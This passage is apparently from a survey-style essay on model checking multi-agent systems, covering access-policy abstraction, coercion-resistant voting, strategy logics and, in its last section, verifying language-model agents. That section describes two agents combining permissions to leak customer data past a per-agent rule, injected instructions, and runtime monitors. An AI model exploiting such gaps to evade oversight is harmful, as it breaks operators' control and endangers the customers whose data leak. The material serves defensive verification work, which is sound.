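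4. Find the part of the condition that blocked the step, and restore its variables. Here that is author(p, Alice). Appointing Alice now requires that she is not an author, and no action in the policy changes who wrote a paper. The formula is true in the new model, which has only two variables.

For step 4, Koleini used Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the test in step 3 had succeeded, the counterexample would have been a real fault in the policy, and the search would have ended. The search must eventually end because each round restores at least one of a finite number of variables.

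Longer counterexamples can fail partway through. In the query about teaching assistants, a lecturer may assign one student to assist another only if the assistant is in a higher year. In the first counterexample, a lecturer makes student 2 the assistant of student 3, and then makes student 3 the assistant of student 2. The test tracks all the full states the system could be in. After the first step, student 2 is in a higher year than student 3 in all of them, so the second step is impossible. Restoring the single fact "student 3 is in a higher year than student 2" was enough to prove the property for ten users.

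When the formula mentions knowledge, a counterexample can have branches. Refuting "Alice knows φ" takes one run to the present state and another to a state that looks the same to Alice but where φ is false. Koleini extended the test to such trees, which must be tested as a whole because branches that are each possible in the full model may not be possible together. In his example, the branches pass through different full states at the point where they should fork, and the tree is spurious because no single state allows both.

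### Which results carry over

Hiding variables produces a smaller model, and any formula in the class ACTLK that is true in that model is also true in the full one. ACTLK formulas may contain K, but their claims about runs must cover all runs, and negation may apply only to basic facts.

The proof uses two properties of the smaller model. First, it contains a counterpart of every run of the full model, and possibly some extra runs. Second, Alice sees less in it, so if she cannot tell two states apart in the full model, she cannot tell their counterparts apart in the smaller one. Therefore, whatever holds on all runs of the smaller model also holds on all runs of the full model, and whatever holds in every state Alice considers possible in the smaller model also holds in every state she considers possible in the full one.

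A claim that some run exists in the smaller model may not hold in the full model, because the run might be one of the extra ones. So if a coalition can reach its goal in the smaller model, someone still has to check that the run is possible in the full model. But if no run in the smaller model reaches the goal, none in the full model does either.

"Alice does not know" is a claim of this uncertain kind, because it means there is some state she cannot rule out. Suppose the abstraction hides the numbers of papers. In the smaller model, Alice then cannot tell the first two rows of the table apart, so the model satisfies the requirement that she must not find out about Bob, and the checker reports that the policy is safe. A false report of safety is the worst kind of error for a security check, and this one happens only because the abstraction hides the numbers Alice uses for her inference.

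A leak found in the smaller model is more reliable. If Alice knows the secret there and the run that leads to it is real, she also knows it in the full model, where she sees at least as much. For requirements with ¬K, Koleini's tool therefore accepts a leak as soon as it has confirmed that the run is real. When it finds no leak, it prompts the user to choose which of Alice's hidden variables to restore, and it continues until it finds a leak or has restored them all. Guessing well which variables Alice could use saves a lot of time.

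The table gives Koleini's results for the two questions about Alice, in a conference with two papers and three users. Size is the number of variables in the decision diagrams.

| Formula | Result | Full model | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice never learns that Bob reviews her paper | False | 6,577 s, size 180 | 148 s, size 80 |
| Alice always learns it | True | 6,546 s, size 180 | 174 s, size 98 |

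The first needed a person's help, while the second ran automatically and took ten rounds. Abstraction reduced the time from almost two hours to about two and a half or three minutes. Most of that time went into building the models and testing counterexamples. Checking the final model took only 3 seconds for the first formula and 21 for the second. Simpler questions needed fewer rounds. The question about authors who review their own papers and the two about bonuses each took one round, and the question that revealed the shorter route to Erik's review took five.

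Still, model checking took minutes for only two papers and three users, a problem that a person can solve by looking at the list. Koleini left the evaluation of large real systems such as EasyChair, Facebook and Google Docs to future work.

### Policies that stay the same

The permissions in these examples change as users act. In policies that Koleini calls stateless, the system grants or denies each request for access, and its answer changes nothing. Multi-step attacks like Dana's cannot happen within such a policy, but users can still infer things from the answers.

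In one of his examples, a car park admits anybody who consents to its rules. Its policy also contains confidential facts, such as whether Bob is a secret agent. Alice submits a signed statement that she consents to the rules if Bob is a secret agent, and a second statement that she accepts the car park's word on whether he is. The car park lets her in. She then repeats the request with one of the statements missing, and it turns her away. Alice can infer that her admission depended on the condition, and therefore that Bob is a secret agent.

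Becker and Koleini developed an algorithm that decides whether a given set of requests can reveal a given fact. It looks for a different policy that gives the same answers to all the requests but in which the fact is false. If there is one, the fact stays secret. This is the same idea as K, with policies in place of states. The algorithm always finds the right answer, but only for a finite set of requests that contain no variables.

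Large cloud services now routinely run automatic checks on stateless policies. Amazon Web Services, for example, has a tool called Zelkova that translates access policies into logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers, including Z3. Customers can use it to check whether anyone outside their organisation has access to a file store, or whether a new version of a policy allows anything the old one did not.

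These checks compare what policies allow at one moment. They don't search for sequences of steps in which users change the policies, although cloud users can have permission to do that. For example, an employee who may attach policies to her own account can give herself every other permission. A customer can check whether a policy allows that action, but first has to know that the action is dangerous. If the attack takes several harmless-looking steps by different people, as with the two managers, there may be no single action to check for. A comparison of permissions would also miss what Alice can work out from the number of Bob's papers, because it treats information as protected if the policy denies requests to read it.

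## An electronic voting system: strategies under partial information and too many states

The conference system had to stop Alice from finding out who reviews her paper. Keeping votes secret in an election is harder, because somebody may pressure the voter herself into revealing her vote. If she can prove how she voted, a coercer can demand the proof and punish her for refusing. *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) models this with two agents, a voter and a coercer.

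### A receipt and a threat

The voter votes for candidate 1 or candidate 2. When she leaves the polling station, she either gives the coercer proof of her vote, such as a photo of the ballot, or refuses. The coercer then punishes her or lets her go. If she refuses, he cannot tell which candidate she voted for.

Suppose he wants her to vote for candidate 1. Let c be the coercer and v the voter. The formula

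⟨⟨c⟩⟩F (¬vote₁ → pun)

means that he has a strategy which guarantees that, sooner or later, she has either voted for candidate 1 or suffered punishment. It is true at the start. His strategy is to spare her if she shows a proof for candidate 1 and to punish her otherwise. It is uniform, because it treats all refusals alike. The voter has no strategy that avoids both outcomes, so ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G (¬pun ∧ ¬vote₁) is false.

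But a coercer who punishes everybody also satisfies the first formula, and his threat gives nobody a reason to obey. Kurpiewski has another formula for the other half of the threat, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G (K_c vote₁ → ¬pun), which means that the coercer can spare every voter he knows to have obeyed. That is just as easy on its own, since he could simply never punish anyone. A working threat needs one strategy that does both:

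⟨⟨c⟩⟩( F (¬K_c vote₁ → pun) ∧ G (K_c vote₁ → ¬pun) )

The strategy above satisfies this formula too. The formula belongs to ATL\*, which extends ATL by letting a coalition's goal combine temporal operators freely. It is not in ATL because ATL allows only one temporal operator after each coalition.

The coercer cannot make the voter reveal her vote in this model, because she can always refuse. He can only make refusing costly.

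### Selene

Selene is a voting protocol designed to make such threats useless by letting voters fake their evidence. Jamroga, Masko and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting*. Before the election, an authority prepares one encrypted tracker for each voter. After the voting, it publishes every vote in plain text next to its tracker. Voters receive a code that reveals their own tracker only after the votes are published, for instance by text message. A coerced voter can ask for a false code that leads to somebody else's vote for the coercer's candidate, provided that somebody did vote for that candidate.

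The model leaves out the cryptography and has four kinds of agents: the election authority, ordinary voters, coerced voters and coercers. A coerced voter hears the coercer's demand, fills in her vote, encrypts it and sends it. She can also vote several times, a known defence against family members who watch her vote at home. Once the votes are public, she decides whether to compute a false tracker, then shows the coercer either the false tracker or the real one.

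The property they check is whether the coercer has a strategy such that, at the end of the election, he knows about it if the voter has voted for candidate i. Without the part that counts the rounds of repeated voting, one can write it as

⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ((end ∧ vote_i) → K_c vote_i)

This is false for a protocol that protects its voters. Jamroga and colleagues require the strategy to succeed from every state the coercer considers possible at the start, as in the strongest level of ability from the door example.

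### Where working backwards goes wrong

The algorithm that found the robots' route to Bob cannot answer such questions, because it checks for a good move in one state at a time. In a small example of the problem, a coercer waits outside a voting booth to get a receipt. In each state he can threaten the voter or try to collect the receipt.

| State | If he threatens | If he collects |
|---|---|---|
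| s1: she has not voted yet | She votes and keeps the receipt (s2) | She takes fright and leaves (s4) |
| s2: she has voted and has a receipt | She tears it up (s4) | He gets the receipt (s3) |
| s3: he has the receipt | s3 | s3 |
| s4: there is no receipt to be had | s4 | s4 |

The curtain is closed in both s1 and s2, so he cannot tell them apart, and he doesn't remember what he has already done.

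The algorithm starts with the set {s3}. It adds s2, because collecting works there, and then s1, because a threat leads to s2. It concludes that the coercer can get the receipt starting from s1. But this relies on the strategy "threaten in s1, collect in s2", which he cannot follow. If he always threatens, the voter tears up the receipt, and if he always collects, she leaves before she has one.

With full information, the move chosen in s2 doesn't restrict the move chosen in s1, so the algorithm can handle the two states in separate rounds. Under a uniform strategy, the choice in one state restricts the choice in the other, but the algorithm doesn't record this restriction. The conflict in the lock example was between two possible settings of the lock, but here it is between two stages of the same run, which could be hundreds of steps apart in a larger model.

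A better formula of the same kind would not help in general, because one-step abilities and simple fixed points cannot express everything that ATL with uniform strategies can. Kurpiewski cites a 2011 proof of this by Bulling and Jamroga.

### How hard the question is

The difficulty depends on what the agents see, what they remember and how complicated the goal may be.

| Logic | What agents see | Memory | Complexity of checking |
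|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | Everything | Makes no difference | P-complete |
| ATL | Part of the state | None | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ATL | Part of the state | Perfect | Undecidable |
| ATL\* | Everything | Perfect | 2EXPTIME-complete |

With full information, the backward algorithm adds each state at most once and never backtracks. Its running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula.

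For an agent with partial information and no memory, a strategy is a list with one action for each group of states that look alike to it. A checker could guess the list, delete the moves that the list excludes, and test the remaining runs in polynomial time, so a single question about ability is in NP. A formula may contain many such questions, some negated or nested, so the checker may need the answers to a polynomial number of NP problems. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that can be solved this way.

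The guessing is hard to avoid when two agents must cooperate without seeing the same things. Kurpiewski illustrates this with a model built from the clauses "x1 or x2" and "not x1 or x2". Each state stands for one part of one clause. Agent 1 sees only the clause and names one of its parts. Agent 2 sees only the variable and declares it true or false. They lose if agent 1 names the part the state stands for and agent 2's declaration makes that part false. Since agent 2 has to give the same answer about x2 in both clauses, the pair can be sure of winning exactly when some assignment makes both clauses true. Here they can win if agent 1 always names x2 and agent 2 declares it true. With many clauses, finding their strategy is the same kind of problem as finding a set of grants for the robots.

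Perfect memory lets an agent act differently after every history, and there are infinitely many histories, so the checker can no longer write a strategy down as a finite list. The problem is still decidable for a single agent, but Dima and Tiplea proved in 2011 that it is undecidable for two agents who see different things. One can build models in which two such agents can win only by reproducing the run of a given computer program step by step. A checker for all such models could decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

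To check an ATL\* formula, a program first translates the coalition's goal into a deterministic automaton that follows a run and tracks how much of the goal has been achieved. The size of this automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal, which is why ATL\* is hard to check. The program then combines the automaton with the model and solves the resulting game between the coalition and the other agents.

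In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present the first dedicated tool for the whole of ATL\*. In one experiment, they used a fixed model of about 1,000 states and lengthened the goal, which was to reach 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The running time grew linearly for goals of up to eleven parts and exponentially from twelve. With nineteen parts, all three programs they used for the translation ran out of resources.

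They also compared ATL\*AS with an extension of MCMAS that handles a more expressive logic. In this test, several processes compete for a resource, and each must be able to make sure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | Extended MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 3 | 21 | 1.63 s | 3.96 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 s | 4,339 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s |

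The last entry is almost 17 hours for a model with 257 states. ATL\*AS was about 2,800 times as fast, although the two problems are in the same complexity class.

### Eleven states per voter

As with the delivery robots, "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of transitions, and nobody describes an election transition by transition. In the input language of Jamroga and colleagues, a template describes one voter, and the header "Voter[3]" creates three of them. Changing the 3 to a 10 adds seven voters to the model but only one character to the file.

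Kurpiewski's model with one voter and two candidates has eleven states: one before the vote, two after it, four after she has handed over the proof or refused, and four more in which the coercer has punished her. If more voters are added, each acting at their own pace, and the coercer deals with each of them separately, the total number of states is the product of the numbers for each voter.

| Voters | States |
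|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 121 |
| 3 | 1,331 |
| 6 | 1,771,561 |
| 10 | About 26 billion |

An algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states therefore takes time exponential in the number of voters. Decision diagrams, which MCMAS also uses, can delay the problem. When Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested their method on a model of a counter, the version that lists states one by one took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the version with decision diagrams took less than an hour and a half for over three million. But according to Kurpiewski, MCMAS handles uniform strategies very inefficiently because it was designed mainly for full information.

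### A lower and an upper bound

Exact answers take so much computation that Kurpiewski and his colleagues compute two approximate ones instead. If the first is "yes", the coalition has the ability, and if the second is "no", the coalition lacks it.

The lower bound keeps the backward search but makes it deal with whole groups of lookalike states at once. For a single coercer who wants to reach a goal, it works like this:

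1. Start with the states in which he knows that he has reached the goal.
2. Take a group of states that he cannot tell apart. Add it if a single uniform plan leads from every state in the group into the set, even if this takes several steps within the group.
3. Repeat until there is nothing to add.

Each group enters the set with its own plan, and no two groups overlap, so the plans always combine into a uniform strategy. In the receipt example, s1 and s2 form a group. Neither threatening nor collecting works from both states, so the group stays out of the set and the lower bound is "no".

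An earlier version required every state in the group to reach the set in exactly one step, which missed some easy cases. Suppose the coercer could insist, and insisting led from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3. He would always get the receipt this way, but it would take two steps from s1, so insisting would not have met the earlier requirement. For a coalition, two states belong to the same group if they are linked by a chain of states in which each neighbouring pair is indistinguishable to at least one member.

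For the upper bound, the checker assumes that the coalition has full information, runs the ordinary algorithm, and requires success in every state the members consider possible. A coalition can do everything with full information that it can do with partial information, so if the coercer fails with full information, it also fails with partial information.

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
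|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The coalition has the ability |
| No | No | The coalition does not have it |
| No | Yes | Unknown |

The receipt example falls in the last row, although we know that the coercer cannot get the receipt. If we add a state s0 in which he knows where he is, and from which every action leads to s2, he can start there and then collect in s2. This strategy never passes through s1, but the lower bound still requires collecting to work in s1, so the lower bound remains "no" and the upper bound remains "yes". The result is again "unknown", although the coercer now has a winning strategy.

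An upper bound of "no" proves that the coercer has no attack on the voting protocol, and a lower bound of "yes" proves that an attack exists. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive and isn't evidence either way, so it would be a mistake for an auditor to report it as "no attack found".

For a single agent, computing both bounds takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For larger coalitions, the time depends on the size of the groups of states. If the members see very different things, a chain of pairs of lookalike states can link almost the whole model into one group, and the method then saves no time.

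Both bounds also remain correct for agents with perfect memory, because a strategy that works without memory also works with it, and memory gives no advantage to agents with full information. The method can therefore solve some instances of a problem that no algorithm can solve in general.

When the bounds disagree, one can search for a strategy directly. Kurpiewski's search starts from the initial state and extends a partial strategy one choice at a time, backtracking when it gets stuck. It drops an action if another action has the same entry points but can lead to only some of the same exits. The search settles the question if it finds a winning strategy or finishes without finding one, but not if it runs out of time first.

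These methods are part of Kurpiewski's model checker STV (StraTegic Verifier), which he has tried on Selene, the card game bridge, teams of drones and factory robots. He reports speed-ups over existing tools, often of several orders of magnitude, and conclusive answers for many models with millions of states. The simple voting model would reach that size with six or seven voters.

### Skipping orders and merging states

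Many of the states in an election exist only because the voters can act in any order. Suppose three voters each encrypt a ballot. They can do so in six orders, which all end in the same state but together pass through eight combinations of finished and unfinished ballots. Partial-order reduction explores only one order, which has four states. For ten voters, it reduces 1,024 combinations to 11.

The reduction may fix the order of two steps only if neither affects the other and their order doesn't change whether the formula is true. Encrypting a ballot meets these conditions if the formula is about the coercer and he sees nothing of the encryption. Giving him a receipt does not, because it changes what he knows and what he can do next.

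Some formulas could still have different answers on the full and reduced models. The operator X ("in the next state") depends on which step comes next, and the reduction can change that. Jamroga and colleagues therefore leave out X, and they also exclude formulas in which one coalition's ability appears inside another's. This second restriction rules out, for example, the claim that a voter can keep the coercer unable to punish her. They can still check whether she can avoid punishment, which is usually more pressing. They extended the reduction to formulas with knowledge operators and proved that it preserves the answers, so unlike the bounds, it adds no "unknown" results.

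Three-valued abstraction merges states whose differences may not matter. With five candidates, the one-voter model has 26 states. If the coercer cares only about candidate 1, a designer can merge the other four candidates into "somebody else", which brings the model back to 11 states.

Merging states can lose information, so Kurpiewski builds two small models. The pessimistic one underestimates what the coalition can achieve. In it, a fact counts as true in a merged state only if it is true in all the original states, an agent confuses two merged states if it might confuse any of their members, and an action can have any outcome it could have in at least one of the original states. The optimistic model makes the opposite choices and overestimates what the coalition can achieve. If the coalition succeeds in the pessimistic model, it succeeds in the original, and if it fails in the optimistic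 model, it fails in the original. If it fails in the pessimistic model but succeeds in the optimistic one, the answer is "unknown".

In the merged election, the coercer can still spare voters who show a proof for candidate 1 and punish everyone else, so the pessimistic model is enough to prove the first formula. But if the formula concerns votes for candidate 2, a merged vote for "somebody else" is a vote for candidate 2 in only some of the original states. The pessimistic and optimistic models can then give different results, in which case the designer has to split the merged states again. Koleini automated this splitting by using false counterexamples to refine the model. However, Koleini's smaller model could wrongly show that a system was safe. Kurpiewski avoids this error by switching between the pessimistic and optimistic models at each negation.

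One can also combine merging with the lower and upper bounds, which reduces the cost further but adds another source of "unknown".

### Five servers under attack

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli deal with partial information differently in a cybersecurity scenario. An attacker scans servers, exploits a weakness to get in, and then gains administrator rights. Two defenders protect five servers. They can monitor a server, remove malicious processes or restore the machine, and their actions draw on a shared budget. They learn what has happened on a server only by monitoring it, which shows them six warning flags.

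The exact problem is undecidable, since the defenders have partial information and perfect memory. The model therefore gives them full information but limits what they may do. It keeps a suspicion level between 0 and 2 for each defender and server, calculated from the flags, and this level determines which actions are available. Models with more than a million states took less than an hour to check. For an attack on confidential data lasting ten steps, the authors looked for the smallest budget that makes

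⟨⟨D₁,D₂⟩⟩F G ¬compromised₁

true. It came to 10 when the defenders judged the flags in proportion, 12 when a single critical flag raised full suspicion, and 14 under each of two other rules.

These budgets are probably too low for real defenders. The suspicion levels prevent a defender from restoring a server for no visible reason, but a strategy in the model can still base its choice among the available actions on the whole state, so it can always send a defender to monitor the server the attacker is on. The result is comparable to Kurpiewski's upper bound. If these defenders fail on a given budget, defenders who see less would fail on it too, but if they succeed, real defenders might still fail. Giving the attacker full information is a cautious assumption, because it can only overestimate what a real attacker could do.

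The formula is also weaker than the description suggests. The paper's stated goal is that no server should remain compromised, but the formula covers only server 1. On a run that ends after ten steps, "from some time on, always" is true whenever the server is clean in the last state. An attacker who copied the data in step 6 and lost access in step 9 would count as defeated. To protect confidential data, the defenders need G ¬compromised for every server, which may require a larger budget.

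### Strategies short enough to follow

A voter can protect herself only with a strategy she can carry out. If the only one that works has forty special cases, a proof that it exists is of little use to her. NatATL, a version of ATL for "natural" strategies, addresses this by limiting a strategy's size. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k γ means that coalition A can ensure γ with a strategy of size at most k. A strategy is a list of rules, such as "if she shows a proof for candidate 1, spare her; otherwise, punish her". The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the size is the total length of the conditions. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone used such strategies in 2022 to measure how usable the security of a voting protocol is.

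The limit on strategy size makes sense for voters, but it can mislead when the coalition is the attacker. Even if a proof shows that the coercer has no successful strategy of size 5, a coercer with a laptop could still succeed with one of size 50.

For memoryless strategies and a fixed k, model checking takes polynomial time, but with a large constant factor. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the number of candidate strategies that grows exponentially with the square of k. With eight symbols for the conditions and two actions, the bound is 16,384 for k = 2 and about a billion for k = 3. If k is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete again. Model checking remains decidable for natural strategies with memory, because their conditions on the past must also be short.

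### Letting a language model guess

Checking a proposed memoryless strategy is easy. Almost all the effort goes into finding one, which Aruta and colleagues leave to a language model, Qwen3-32B. It receives the system model, the coalition, the goal and the size limit, and replies with a list of rules for each agent. A program rejects replies that break the format or refer to actions that do not exist. The model checker VITAMIN then tests whether the strategy is within the size limit and achieves the goal on every run. If the strategy fails, the language model may get an explanation and another try.

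A bad proposal from the language model can waste time, but it doesn't affect soundness, because the answer is "yes" only after VITAMIN has verified the strategy. Soundness depends on VITAMIN and on the description of the system, as it would if a person had proposed the strategy.

In a test on 1,411 problems, the outcome was right in 92 percent of cases. In 41 of the others, the language model proposed a strategy that failed the check, and in the remaining 72 it offered no valid strategy although one exists under ordinary ATL, which has no size limit. Some of these 72 may not be mistakes, since there may have been no strategy within the size limit. But the figures leave out another 51 problems on which the model's reply hit the length limit before it was complete. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 89 percent.

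Aruta and colleagues compare their system with NatSTV, which searches through natural strategies systematically. NatSTV took less than a second for 6 states and about five minutes for 12, and ran out of time at 14. Their system took about 70 seconds for 6 states and 200 seconds for 50 states with a coalition of eleven agents and k = 100. Raising the limit k never makes a winning strategy harder to propose, because every strategy allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a large one. If a systematic search finishes without finding a strategy, there is none within the limit, but if the language model finds nothing, there may still be one.

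An auditor who wants to show that a coercer is powerless needs that kind of proof. This system can supply it only when the ordinary ATL check that runs alongside finds that no strategy of any size would work. The strategies in these tests may also refer to any fact in the state, so the designer would have to restrict a coercer's strategies to conditions the coercer can see. The whole model also has to fit into the language model's input. The largest model in the comparison had 50 states, while the simple election with two voters has 121.

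## Agents built on language models: what a model of them has to contain

A checker can test a strategy that a language model proposes, because the checker already has a complete model of the system in which the strategy has to work. An agent that runs on a language model is harder to check, because nobody can write down the rule by which it chooses its next step. Such an agent reads text and calls tools, such as a mail program or a database. For two earlier kinds of agent, designers either wrote the rule themselves or trained a network small enough to translate into inequalities.

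### Readable rules and small networks

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for verifying agents that take over the high-level decisions of a pilot or operator, while an ordinary control system does the steering. The agent's program consists of beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan specifies what to do given certain beliefs and goals. Where possible, the checker runs the agent's actual program in every way it can run, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent.

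The model represents the outside world only as input to the agent. Dennis and colleagues work out from the program which observations can reach the agent, and then try all combinations of them. Ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 combinations each time the agent looks. They check G Bel ¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening", instead of G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". The result therefore covers the agent's decisions but not their effects. An agent that passes the check can still hit a truck on a runway if a sensor reports that the runway is empty. Ruling that out takes separate assumptions about the sensors and the control system, and the method is meant to keep those assumptions visible to the people who rely on the result.

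In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) studied agents that perceive through neural networks but act by written rules. In their example, two aircraft are dangerously close, and each has its own warning system. Each system has nine networks, one for each piece of advice it could have given last, and each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 nodes and nine outputs. Every second, the system issues new advice and the pilot picks one of two accelerations. The main formula, ⟨⟨own⟩⟩Xᵏ safe, means that one pilot has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, whatever the other pilot does.

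Each hidden node outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One yes-or-no variable and a few linear inequalities can describe this exactly, so a standard solver can handle the whole question as a set of inequalities. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of seconds of flight. When the aircraft started about 50 or 90 feet apart, the fastest procedure checked five seconds of flight in about ten seconds. When they started about 10 or 30 feet apart, no procedure checked more than three seconds of flight within the one-hour limit. Without a bound on the length of the flight, the problem is undecidable. The strategies also need not be uniform, so a "yes" may depend on information that the pilot does not have, as with the robot that sees only the colour of the floor.

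*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends this line of work to networks with memory and to properties without a time bound. It uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators F, G and X but no coalitions. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, as if the formula began with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩. The checker looks either for runs that end in a loop, since a loop describes an infinite run in finitely many steps, or for a condition that no step can break. These procedures cannot settle every case, and they don't address what an agent can bring about against other agents. They are also a long way from handling a language model with billions of parameters.

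### A customer file, a shared note and outside mail

For language-model agents, we can start with an example in which the agents' inner workings don't matter. Agent A may read a customer file and write a shared note. Agent B may read the note and send mail outside the company. Both can also wait. Anything B does before the customer's data reach it changes nothing, so there are five reachable states:

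| State | What has happened | Move that leads on |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | Nothing yet | A reads the file |
| s1 | A has read the file | A writes the data into the note |
| s2 | The note contains the data | B reads the note |
| s3 | B has read the note | B sends the contents outside |
| s4 | The data have leaked | None |

Let "leaked" be true only in s4. The backward algorithm from the oxygen tank example gives these results:

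| Formula | True in |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F leaked | s4 |
| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F leaked | s2, s3, s4 |
| ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩F leaked | All five states |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬leaked | None |

As with the door, neither agent can force the outcome alone at the start, but the two can together. The counterexample to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬leaked is the run from s0 to s4, and the agents have permission for every step. An administrator who reviews the two permission lists separately would find that A cannot send mail and B cannot open customer files, and might approve both.

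The second row also shows that once the data are in the note, withdrawing A's permission to write no longer helps, because B can leak the data without A's help. Withdrawing "send" from B in s3 makes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬leaked true, provided that the mail system can detect when B is in s3.

Ten files, each with its own note, can each be in any of the five stages, which makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states. If the files are independent, the designer can check one and apply the result to the rest. This shortcut no longer works once A puts two customers into the same note.

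### A leak that B does not know about

A company might give B the rule "never send what you know to be confidential". To see whether this helps, suppose that A can also write the note from public information, without opening the file, and then has nothing more to do. This adds three states: n2, in which the note contains public information; n3, in which B has read it; and n4, in which B has sent it. The note doesn't include the source of its contents, so B cannot tell s3 from n3, or s4 from n4.

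Let "sent" mean that B has sent the note outside, and let "conf" mean that the note contains customer data. The rule is then

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (sent → ¬K_B conf)

and it is true. In s4, B has sent customer data, but it considers n4 possible, where the data are public, so it does not know that the note is confidential. The leak happens and B has kept its rule. A remembers opening the file, so A and B have distributed knowledge that the note is confidential, but no rule requires them to combine what they know.

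A stricter rule would allow B to send only what it knows to be harmless: sent → K_B ¬conf. This would prevent the leak, but B never knows that a note is harmless either, so it could not send any notes. A better solution is for the software to mark every note that A writes after opening a customer file. B can then tell s3 from n3, and the original rule forbids it to send in s3. The software has to add the mark itself, because A might leave it out.

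The original rule resembles the properties that Dennis and colleagues check, which are about what an agent does given its beliefs. A checker can at least confirm from the program that their agents follow such a rule, but we could only assume that B does.

### The language model as an oracle

The usual solution is to assume nothing about how the language model chooses. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle, which may choose any action that the surrounding software allows. That software, called the orchestration layer, is an ordinary program that passes text to the language model, reads its replies and runs the tools. It has observable states such as "waiting for a person" or "tool running", and Fang's test agent has about 120 of them. In the model of A and B above, each agent can likewise take any of its actions or wait.

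Replacing a language model with an oracle that can pick any allowed action is sound for claims about all runs. The language model always picks one of the allowed actions, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in its input, so the checker has already examined the resulting run. If ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬leaked is true with oracles in place of A and B, it is also true when A and B are any two language models. Results from Koleini's abstractions of access policies carry over to the full model for the same reason. The argument holds only if the list of actions is complete and the software is described correctly.

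The disadvantage is that such a proof can never rely on the language model's good behaviour. Suppose B's developer has trained it not to forward customer data, and it has refused a million times in a row. The oracle may still send the data, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬leaked is still false. The check can prove only what the surrounding software guarantees, for instance that the mail tool never runs without a person's approval. It can't prove that an agent will do its job. The property "every customer gets an answer" fails because an oracle may wait for ever.

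Formulas about what one agent can do need more care. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F leaked is false in s0 only because B might not cooperate. If the real B forwards every note it reads, A can cause a leak on its own by writing one note. To rule out a leak, the designer therefore has to check the coalition of all agents, as with the conference policies. For a useful goal, a formula can instead overstate what the agents will achieve. If ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩F done is true, some series of choices finishes the job, but the language models may never find it.

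Fang provides 23 templates for properties in LTL. They cover the agent's memory, its tools, its dealings with people, and its use of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside services. One of them forbids an agent to delete something and later send an e-mail. A similar template for the example would be

¬F (read_file ∧ F send_mail)

meaning that nobody sends outside mail after A has opened a customer file. This would prevent the leak, along with all the harmless mail that B might send afterwards.

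The oracle model covers everything an agent could do, but Fang's experiments check only recorded runs, each of which shows what the agent did once. The runs come from an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, in 15 invented scenarios of 8 to 42 steps. The check was right 86.67 percent of the time, which matches 13 out of 15. A simpler method, which tests conditions before and after each action, reached 80 percent, or 12 out of 15, and by Fang's own test the difference is not statistically significant. Some figures are hard to reconcile with so few scenarios, such as an accuracy of 95.33 percent on the eight easy ones. The paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, so it is better evidence that the approach is possible than that it works well.

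### Workflow graphs and estimated probabilities

Many developers already write part of the model without intending to, because popular frameworks for language-model agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, have them define a graph that fixes which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from four such frameworks and checks it before the agents run.

The tool turns each rule into a small automaton. For the rule "no outside mail after reading a customer file unless a person approves in between", the automaton has three states. Reading a customer file moves it from "clear" to "file read", approval moves it back, and sending outside mail while it is in "file read" moves it to "violation". The checker pairs every node of the graph with every state of the automaton and looks for a path that ends in "violation". A graph with 5,000 nodes gives only 15,000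 pairs, which helps explain why such checks took less than a second.

Of 18 workflows selected for the paper, five had structural defects, such as dead ends or exits that no path could reach. Ten had no step requiring human approval, which matters only if the workflow needs one. This kind of check would find the leak if A and B were part of one workflow. If they were in separate workflows that shared only the note, neither graph would contain the whole path, and both could pass.

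The graph also has to exist before the agents start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, points out that most deployed agents plan as they go, in response to what they find. For an agent that freely chooses among its tools, the graph may be a single node with an arrow back to itself.

The alternative is to learn the model from the agent's behaviour. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a program that monitors an agent's inputs and outputs, translates them into events and builds a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several states, each with its own probability. The program updates this model while the agent works, and a probabilistic model checker uses it to calculate, for example, how likely the agent is to fail within given limits. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the survey, learns a similar model from earlier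 runs. In driving scenarios, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.

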